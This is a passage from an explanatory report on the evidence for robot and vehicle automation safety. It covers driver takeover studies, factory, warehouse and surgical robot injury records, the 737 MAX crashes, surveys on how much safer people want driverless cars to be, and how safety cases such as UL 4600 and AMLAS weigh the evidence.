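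Handing over control safely depends partly on how long the driver takes to respond. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took back control of an automated car at 70 mph, without any emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and about 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which the car would travel about 800 metres. People respond faster when the danger is obvious, so these times probably overestimate how long drivers would take in an emergency, but they show how much warning a car should give when it can.

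Drivers can take over quickly but still do it poorly. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner, but they braked more often and checked their mirrors less. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 takeover studies and found that people took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment. This supports Bainbridge's point about practice, so experiments with repeated takeovers probably overstate how prepared drivers would be on the road.

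Takeover studies usually include a warning, but a car that misperceives a situation may not give one. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018. Their 76 drivers supervised a car that steered itself almost perfectly for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still hit the object. They were looking at it when they crashed, so cameras that check where a driver is looking would not have prevented these crashes. Many of these drivers had expected the car to deal with the object.

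Road data do not show that Level 2 systems make up for this weakness. In 2024, the Insurance Institute and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared crash and insurance records for BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation. Neither institute found convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking has a much better record, perhaps because it acts only when the driver has failed to brake and gives them little reason to stop paying attention.

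Tesla has long published lower crash rates for miles driven with Autopilot, its Level 2 system. But drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and driver age, most of the apparent advantage disappeared. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which closed in 2024, found many crashes in which an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds beforehand. These cases show that driver supervision can fail, but they cannot establish how often, because an investigation of crashes leaves out the times when drivers intervened successfully.

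People supervise automated systems better when it is their job. Waymo's 2020 review of its testing in Arizona covered 6.1 million miles, nearly all of them with trained drivers ready to take over. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo's simulations predicted another 29 if the drivers had not intervened, so the drivers apparently prevented about 60% of the total. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on the simulations, and some of the 18 contacts were probably unavoidable. The review is still good evidence that a trained person can catch many of an immature system's mistakes.

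That result may not carry over to car owners, who have no such training and often turn on automation so that they can pay less attention. Professional supervisors can lose attention too, as Uber's test driver did in Tempe. Supervisors also wait longer between mistakes as a robot improves, so a company cannot assume that the 60% will hold.

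## Robots in factories, operating theatres and aircraft

American factories have used robots since 1961, so factory robots have a much longer safety record than driverless cars. That record agrees with the car data in that places with more robots have fewer injuries overall, though perhaps not fewer deaths. But most factory robots repeat programmed movements behind a fence, surgeons steer nearly all surgical robots by hand, and aircraft automation relies mainly on hand-written software. These records are therefore better evidence about automation in general than about learned controllers.

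### Injuries in factories

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used US government injury records for 2005 to 2011, collected from about 80,000 employers a year. Nobody had recorded which plants owned robots, so the researchers estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990. For example, if a fifth of an area's workers made cars, and car plants nationwide added ten robots per 1,000 workers, the area's exposure rose by two robots per 1,000 workers.

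Companies may buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries, such as replacing an old and dangerous production line. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted US robot use from robot use in nine European countries. They also checked that areas that later gained robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001. The table shows the estimated effect of 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers.

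| Type of injury | Average per 100 workers a year | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 (−16%) |
| Injuries causing days off, restricted work or a job transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 (−20%) |
| Injuries causing days off | 2.15 | +0.13 (could be chance) |

The difference between the table's last two rows implies that injuries leading only to restricted work or a transfer fell by almost half. Injuries that kept people off work did not clearly fall, with a margin of error from a 6% drop to an 18% rise. The table also describes a larger increase in robot exposure than the country experienced, which was only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers over the period. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that this increase prevented 0.33 injuries per 100 workers, less than 5% of the average.

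The same team also found that greater exposure to robots in Germany was associated with a 5% fall in reported disability. In a VoxDev summary of their 2025 study, Luo and colleagues link industrial robots to safer workplaces in Chinese cities.

Deaths may have moved in the opposite direction. In *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to 33 US states and found that 10% more exposure to robots was associated with 0.9% fewer nonfatal injuries but 1.3% more fatal ones. For 1996 to 2010, they estimate that robots prevented about 33,000 nonfatal injuries a year and added 42 deaths. Using standard economic values for injuries and lives, they calculate that the added deaths offset 14% to 27% of the benefit of fewer injuries.

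Robots probably did not strike most of those 42 people. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national register of workplace deaths and found 41 involving robots in 26 years, or fewer than two a year. His keyword search probably missed some, but to explain the gap it would have had to miss more than 95% of them. Robots may instead have changed the work left to people, or the states that adopted more robots may have differed in some other way that affected deaths. The estimate is a reason to count deaths separately, but it comes from a working paper covering only 33 states and does not prove that robots cause deaths.

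Workplace records also leave out harm outside work. Gihleb and colleagues found that the same increase in exposure to robots raised drug- and alcohol-related deaths by 10.5% in the affected US areas, perhaps because people lost jobs or feared losing them. They found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where growth in service jobs largely made up for losses in manufacturing.

### Fences, force limits and protective stops

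A fence removes the hardest perception problem a factory robot could face. If nobody can enter its work area while it is moving, the robot doesn't need to recognise people, predict where they will walk or decide how to avoid them. Opening the gate triggers a protective stop, which halts the robot regardless of its program. Fixtures hold each part in the same position, so the robot rarely has to handle an unfamiliar arrangement.

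The protection weakens when a worker has to enter the robot's cell. Of the 41 deaths Layne found, at least 24 happened during maintenance, often while a worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit the victim. In 1984, investigators examined the death of a man who had entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power. The robot had made a normal movement in a space its programmers had assumed would be empty. The standard defence is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch so nobody can restart the machine.

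Engineers have two main ways to protect people without a fence. The first is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop in time. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm approaches them at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm about 0.3. The robot must start stopping while they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error.

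The second way is to limit how hard the robot can push. An international specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, sets a limit of about 140 newtons for a trapped hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg. The limit does not depend on the robot recognising the hand, so it still works if the robot mistakes the hand for a box, but it offers much less protection if the robot is holding a knife.

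Separation also depends on sensors that can detect the part of the body at risk. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* describes a driverless forklift that killed a warehouse worker despite its safety sensors. Layne, describing what appears to be the same death, reports that the worker was removing debris from the forklift when it started moving again. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues studied 77 severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and called for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single limb.

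Injury claims have fallen even as more people work beside robots. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. The annual number fell by 51% over the period, and claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61%. The researchers suggest that new safety standards helped. This is plausible, but manufacturing employment in Ohio also shrank over those years, and the pandemic disrupted work in 2020.

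About three-quarters of the claims involved people working together with a robot. This doesn't show that collaborative work is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many hours people spent on it. The robot was also not always the cause. It had no power in 202 claims, and many others involved strained muscles or falls.

### A faster pace in warehouses

Robots can also injure people indirectly by changing the pace of their work. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines bring shelves to workers, who stand at a station and pick out items. This saves the workers miles of walking but makes them repeat the same movements.

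Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones in data from 141 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, moved them to lighter duties at most. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) adds that the increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day, and that some workers in robotic warehouses reported having to pick items two to three times as fast.

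Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting mix of injuries. A warehouse with 100 injuries of each kind would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe ones after introducing robots, an 18% rise in the total. Total harm would still fall if a severe injury were at least twice as bad as a non-severe one. The result also depends on whether injuries are counted per worker or per item. If each worker picks twice as many items and has 77% more non-severe injuries, the number of those injuries per item falls by about 11%. The rate per item may matter to a regulator comparing ways to deliver a parcel, but each worker still faces a higher risk of non-severe injury per shift.

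Other comparisons conflict. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% above other Amazon sites. Amazon states that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and of injuries causing lost time. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict, since a count of serious injuries that includes people moved to lighter duties would include much of what Ravindran and colleagues call non-severe. Neither comparison separates the effect of robots from that of a site's size, age or products.

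Amazon's own research provides some evidence that the pace of work causes injuries. An internal study of people picking from robotic shelves found that back injuries became more likely as they picked more items, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon says the Senate report relied on selective and outdated information. If pace is the cause, the company could reduce these injuries by lowering its targets or rotating tasks, without changing the robots.

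### Surgical robots

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls while the robot's arms copy those movements on a smaller scale inside the patient. The robot filters out hand tremor, but the surgeon decides where to cut.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients, and instruments sparked or moved unexpectedly.

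These counts cannot give a reliable accident rate. The FDA's database does not record how many operations went well, so the researchers estimated the total from other sources and arrived at about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations. The count of harm is also incomplete. A 2013 study by Cooper and colleagues searched court records and news coverage and found eight cases that companies or hospitals had reported late, wrongly or not at all. If hospitals report one injury in ten, the true rate is ten times the published one, and a campaign that doubled reporting would make robots look twice as dangerous. A report also doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm, since patients can die from their illness or from a surgeon's mistake. There is no comparable rate for human surgeons either, because nobody files a device report when a surgeon slips with an ordinary scalpel.

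Randomised trials avoid these problems by following every patient. In a 2022 trial of bladder removal, Catto and colleagues found wound complications in 5.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 16.0% after open surgery. But robotic surgery uses small incisions, which surgeons can also make without a robot. In a 2017 trial of rectal cancer surgery, Jayne and colleagues found that surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of ordinary keyhole operations, a difference that could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit over open surgery may therefore come from the smaller incisions.

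Robots that perform surgery by themselves are still experimental. In 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University tested a learned controller called SRT-H on the part of a gallbladder removal that involves clipping the duct and the artery and cutting between the clips. One model selected the next step and output it in words, and a second converted those words and the camera images into movements. The first model could also output corrections when a movement went wrong, which addresses the compounding errors seen in laboratory tests of robot arms.

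SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders without help, although it was slower than a surgeon. The robot operated on pig organs outside a living body, so it did not have to cope with breathing or serious bleeding. With only eight attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. By the rule of three, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that it was no worse.

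### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Flying has become far safer as aircraft have become more automated. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Some of this improvement is due to automation, such as ground-proximity systems that warn pilots who are about to fly into a hillside. But engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training also improved, and the overall rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

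Automation helped cause two crashes in the same period. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, and had added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times. In March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight soon after take-off. The pilots cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

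The failure came from a flawed algorithm rather than from faulty learning, since MCAS had no training data and did what its designers had specified. An engineer could have predicted the effect of a sensor stuck at a high value by reading the rule or testing it in a simulator. Broken sensors are also a familiar problem in aviation, which is why aircraft usually carry spares. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and stop it, but its tests had not reproduced the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

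Boeing's correction was also a set of readable rules. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots. Engineers could check each change against the failure it was meant to prevent. They could add the same sensor comparison to a learned controller, but they could not read the model to find which other inputs would make it push the nose down.

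### What would carry over to homes

Some of the gains in these records came from automation. Factory robots took over heavy work that used to injure people, and warehouse robots removed some of the lifting and walking. Those benefits should carry over wherever a robot can do the job. But factory robots have killed few people in large part because of fences, fixed workpieces and power cut-offs, and some of the deaths happened during maintenance, when a person had to cross those barriers.

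Homes have few such restrictions. Sinha and colleagues point out that a household robot could cause harm without hitting anyone, for example by leaving a blanket on a heater or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Limiting the robot's force would not prevent either. A humanoid robot is also harder to stop safely, because one that balances on two legs can fall over when its power is cut. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly 5 metres.

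None of these injury records provides a usable accident rate for home or humanoid robots. Layne's count ends in 2017, the Ohio claims end in 2020, and both cover only people at work. Individual warnings do not provide a rate either. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a person's skull. Figure denied the allegations. Even if true, they concern how badly a robot could hurt someone, and calculating a rate would require the number of injuries and the hours that robots had spent near people.

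## How much safer people want robots to be

Regulators can know a robot's accident rate precisely and still not know how low it has to be. Researchers have asked the public, mostly about driverless cars, and respondents usually want a robot to be several times as safe as a person. Whether regulators should require this is a separate question, because waiting for a safer robot also leads to deaths.

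### Four to five times as safe

The best-known estimate comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China. The researchers randomly assigned 239 people to judge human-driven cars and 260 to judge self-driving ones. Respondents rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. For each group, they fitted a curve linking the frequency of deaths to the share of people who accepted it, then compared the frequencies that the same share of each group accepted.

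Half the respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but 0.5 from self-driving cars. Across a range of acceptance levels, the rate accepted for human drivers averaged 4.7 times the rate accepted for self-driving cars.

CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018) reported that people would accept self-driving cars if they were four to five times safer than cars with human drivers. The survey doesn't quite support this, because respondents didn't have to say how many times safer the cars should be. The ratio compares the death rates they said they would accept from self-driving cars and from human drivers. Actual road deaths in China were about 188 per million people, roughly 90 times what half the respondents said they would accept from human drivers. A self-driving fleet that cut deaths to 40 per million would be almost five times as safe as real drivers, but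 its death rate would still be 80 times what half the respondents said they would accept from self-driving cars.

The ratio has held up fairly well. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, it was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China. Interviewers recruited people in places such as parks and shopping malls, so neither sample is nationally representative.

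The follow-up also asked young Koreans to rate how acceptable the risk of a taxi ride was, from 1 to 10. A human driver of average safety scored 4.6 and an equally safe robot scored 4.0. A robot five times as safe, rated by another group, also scored 4.6. The researchers did not test a robot two or three times as safe, which might have scored just as high. Lower trust in the robot's driving statistically explained the gap between the equally safe taxis, while fear did not. Some respondents may therefore have wanted a wide margin because they doubted that the robot was as safe as they were told.

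### Drivers who rate themselves above average

Some people may also demand a very safe robot because they think they drive very safely themselves. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66%. Half of the sample also said how safe a self-driving car would have to be for them to ride in it, and only 11% of that half would accept one that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted safer cars.

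Most drivers can be better than average if a few are very bad. Imagine 100 drivers who cover the same distance, where 90 have one crash each and ten have nine each. The average is 1.8 crashes, and 90 of the drivers have fewer than that. Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem in a second survey by asking respondents to rank their own safety, since at most half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

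Overconfidence may go along with strict safety demands without causing them. In an online experiment, half of the 1,925 participants were told that most people overrate their own driving. Their average ranking of themselves fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they demanded less safety from human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change.

### Who gets the blame

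When a person and a machine share the driving, people tend to blame the person. Awad and colleagues found that participants blamed the driver more than the car when both had made a mistake, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned that courts might let manufacturers off too lightly, so regulators may need to set the safety rules. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

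The pattern reverses when the machine drives alone. In several experiments, lay people and trial judges held a self-driving car more responsible than a human driver for the same crash. Public pressure may therefore be weakest on the makers of Level 2 cars, whose drivers can fail to react even when they are watching the road. But how people assign blame for a single crash doesn't show how many crashes they would tolerate.

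### People who have ridden in one

Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which exceeds the ratios for injuries in both the Chinese and the Korean survey. Most Americans are still wary of driverless cars. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and found that about a quarter would be comfortable riding alone (*America meets the self-driving car*). In both surveys, and in an earlier one on confidence by JD Power (2024), people who had ridden were far more positive.

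| Survey | Answer | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% |

A ride may reassure people, but people who already feel comfortable are also more likely to take one. In Batur and Pendyala's sample, 7% had ridden. If comfortable people were about eight times as likely as the rest to try a robotaxi, that alone would explain the gap between riders (72%) and non-riders (21%), even if no ride changed anyone's mind. JD Power found 34% confidence among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, so seeing the cars may help, though those cities may differ in other ways. To measure the effect of a first ride, researchers would need to question the same people before and after it.

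The headline figure also depends on which answers are counted. Pew's figure is 7% if it includes only people who would be extremely or very comfortable, but 23% if it also includes those who would be "somewhat comfortable", which is close to Batur and Pendyala's figure. Small changes over time are also hard to interpret. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* cites the motoring organisation AAA's finding that the share of US drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% in a year. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a sample of 888 and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the rise could be chance.

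People's stated tolerance for risk also does not reliably predict their behaviour. The Chinese respondents used roads far deadlier than they said they would accept, presumably because they needed to travel. Shariff and colleagues concede that people's real choices could differ substantially from their answers about a hypothetical service. A majority's answer cannot show what risk is justified, because respondents did not have to weigh the deaths that a stricter standard might cause by keeping robots off the road.

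### The cost of waiting

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for calculating those deaths. The user chooses how fast traffic grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when robot cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also sets how much extra travel robot cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether companies can upgrade those already on the road. The model does not predict these inputs, but uses them to calculate yearly deaths with and without robot cars.

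RAND's *The Enemy of Good* used the model to compare releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce total deaths in the long term under any of the conditions tested, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example from the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

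| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars about 90% safer than people | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Years until robots drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves assume that robot cars improve mainly by driving, so cars in wide use improve faster than a small test fleet. A simplified calculation shows how much this assumption matters. It starts with 40,000 road deaths a year without robots and has the robots' safety and share of miles rise linearly, with the share levelling off at 80%. Early release then saves about 840,000 lives and waiting saves about 430,000, a ratio close to RAND's.

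Even if early release did not speed up learning, and the cars became 90% safer only in 2040, it would still save about 820,000 lives. Nearly all the advantage comes from people starting to switch 20 years sooner. But if a small test fleet could become 90% safer by 2026, waiting until then would save about 835,000 lives, and the delay would lose very few. The assumption that cars need wide deployment to improve quickly matters because it makes the wait long. RAND considered such fast improvement without wide deployment implausible.

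Waymo's record is some evidence against RAND's argument. Its cars already had about 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the country's driving. However, Waymo chose its cities and mapped them in detail, while RAND was considering cars for sale to the public. The result also covers only injury crashes, not deaths.

A robot that is slightly safer than average can also increase crashes if only careful drivers switch to it. Among the 100 imaginary drivers, a robot 10% better than average would have 1.62 crashes over the same distance. Total crashes would rise from 180 to about 236 if only the 90 careful drivers switched, and fall to about 106 if only the ten dangerous ones did. A careful driver is therefore sensible to refuse such a robot. Shariff and colleagues suggest that people who admit to driving badly would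 be good early users.

An early failure could also turn the public against robots. Shariff and colleagues cite AAA polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla. Kalra accepted that a backlash could halt the industry and thought the best policy probably lay between release at 10% and near perfection. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the work.)

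In RAND's example, a backlash would have to be severe to make early release of robot cars the worse choice. Even if a backlash ended robot cars permanently and cancelled every life saved, the chance of it happening would have to be above about 47% for early release to save fewer lives on average. The risk of a backlash is a better argument for a short delay, if engineers can make the cars much safer in that time.

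### Whether a stricter standard is justified

Some of the public's strictness is hard to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. For every 10,000 people, this choice leaves 100 more unprotected to spare one from being harmed by the vaccine. Similarly, a regulator who required robots to be five times as safe as people would reject a driverless car with a third of the human death rate, even though it could prevent 67 of every 100 deaths.

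Consent is a more serious reason to want safer robots, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to encounter a robotaxi. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents felt comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car. Three in four wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and those who had ridden in one were no less likely to want this. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an author who rejects the defence that human drivers would have killed people anyway, and who argues that a drug trial with as many deaths would have stopped.

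The comparison with drugs has limits, since regulators approve medicines that harm some patients, and pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. Lack of consent is a good reason to give the public a voice and to check that robots do not shift danger onto people outside the car. Waymo's cars do not seem to have done so thus far, since they injure far fewer pedestrians than expected from the human benchmark. If pedestrians are safer too, their lack of consent does not seem to justify requiring a fivefold improvement. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers the main ethical issue to be who decides what is safe enough, and on what data. Shariff's surveys asked people only as potential passengers.

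Shared faults justify some extra margin because a fleet can drive for years before one appears. In the earlier example of a rare fault that causes 60 serious crashes in a day, the hidden risk averaged 15 crashes per billion miles. Human drivers have about 210 serious crashes over that distance in Waymo's benchmark, so the fleet's observed rate would have to be at least 7% below the human rate to offset this hidden risk. A worse fault would need a larger margin, as would one that blocked ambulances across a city, but the margin should be based on an estimate of the fault rather than on general unease about robots.

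Uncertainty about rare events can justify a much larger margin. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 22 billion miles to demonstrate a 10% reduction in deaths, so a car approved on the belief that it is 10% safer may actually be more dangerous than human drivers. If the true death rate could be twice the estimate, the estimate has to be below half the human rate to ensure that the car is safer. If it could be five times the estimate, the limit falls to a fifth of the human rate, which is the margin the survey respondents wanted.

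This reasoning supports a standard that loosens as evidence accumulates. A company with 10 million driverless miles would have to show a larger estimated reduction in deaths than one with 10 billion. The extra margin could shrink much sooner for injuries because they are far more common. Schneier also quotes a related argument for regulations designed to change with the technology, because some uncertainty about safety will remain.

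## How safety cases weigh the evidence

No single kind of evidence can show that a robot is safe enough, so companies combine crash rates, experiments and investigations in a structured argument called a safety case. Other dangerous industries adopted safety cases long before robotics companies did. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

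### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this car can drive itself on this city's streets, except in snow, without unreasonable risk". Nobody can test a claim that broad, so engineers divide it into narrower subclaims. They might claim that the car detects pedestrians in time to stop, that its brakes work, and that a remote worker responds to its requests for help within a minute. They attach evidence to each subclaim and list the assumptions behind it. One assumption behind the subclaim about remote workers is that only a few cars will send requests at once, which proved false in San Francisco's 2025 power cut.

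A defeater is a reason the argument could be wrong. Suppose engineers claim that a car always stops for school buses, citing 1,000 simulations in which it did. A video of the car passing a stopped bus would contradict the claim. If the simulator had drawn the stop arms too large, the evidence would be unreliable. If the company had updated the software since the simulations, the evidence could be accurate but describe an older version. Engineers are supposed to look for defeaters, then answer each one or record it as unresolved.

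The people who prepare safety cases don't always look hard enough for danger. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, acknowledges a similar concern that a company may assemble its safety case after the fact and include only the favourable evidence.

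### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case must cover. Koopman led the drafting, and the standard was first published in 2020. It lists topics, such as sensor faults, maintenance and misuse, and the company must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Someone independent of the developers must assess the safety case. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum test distance.

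Companies also have to keep checking their claims after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. If engineers claim that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, they need to count both the passings and the buses. Too many passings would invalidate the claim even if nobody was hurt, so the company could discover the problem long before it showed up in crash rates. But UL 4600 can't guarantee a safe car, because a company could address every topic in the standard with weak arguments and the assessor might accept them.

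ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the robot handles them safely.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A standard closure that the car has passed in tests | An unusual row of barrels that the car would avoid |
| Unsafe | A night closure with flattened cones that the car failed in tests | A police traffic break that nobody thought to test |

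Engineers can make a known unsafe scenario safe by changing the software, or keep the car away from it. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios through testing and driving, a process that Favarò and colleagues call discovery. Nobody can prove that the search is complete, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

### Arguing for a learned component

Neither standard explains in detail how to argue that a learned model is safe. Researchers at the University of York published a method for this in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). A company could apply its six stages to a model that recognises closed lanes.

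1. Engineers work out what the whole car needs from the model. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 freeway closures a year and the company will tolerate one wrong entry. If maps reliably warn the cars about 9,000 of the closures, the model has to handle the other 1,000 and may miss one.
2. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as recognising a closure from 150 metres away, in the dark, in rain and with some cones missing.
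3. They specify the training and test data, and explain why the data cover those conditions.
4. They train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. They test the finished model on data that its developers have not used. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one closure in 1,000, they need about 3,000 closures without a miss.
6. They install the model in the car, check that it still meets the requirements there, and decide what the car should do if the model fails.

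The third stage is the weakest against unfamiliar situations. Engineers have to list the conditions the data should cover, so a condition nobody thought of will be missing from the requirements, the training data and the test.

Other methods can't easily fill this gap. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, testing offers no formal guarantees. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a requirement, scales poorly to large models. It also needs a requirement written as mathematics, and nobody can write "recognise a closed lane" that way. A monitor can check the model while it runs, but usually has no correct answer to compare the model's output with. AMLAS is still useful because it makes engineers write down their assumptions about the data, so reviewers can challenge specific assumptions.

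### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case but not the case itself. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 account as "a methods paper, not a results paper". They divide hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into the car. The case covers remote assistance and roadside crews as well as the driving software.

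*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, poor specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
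| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a model such as the always-attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
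| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce them |
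| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, with the option of suspending it |

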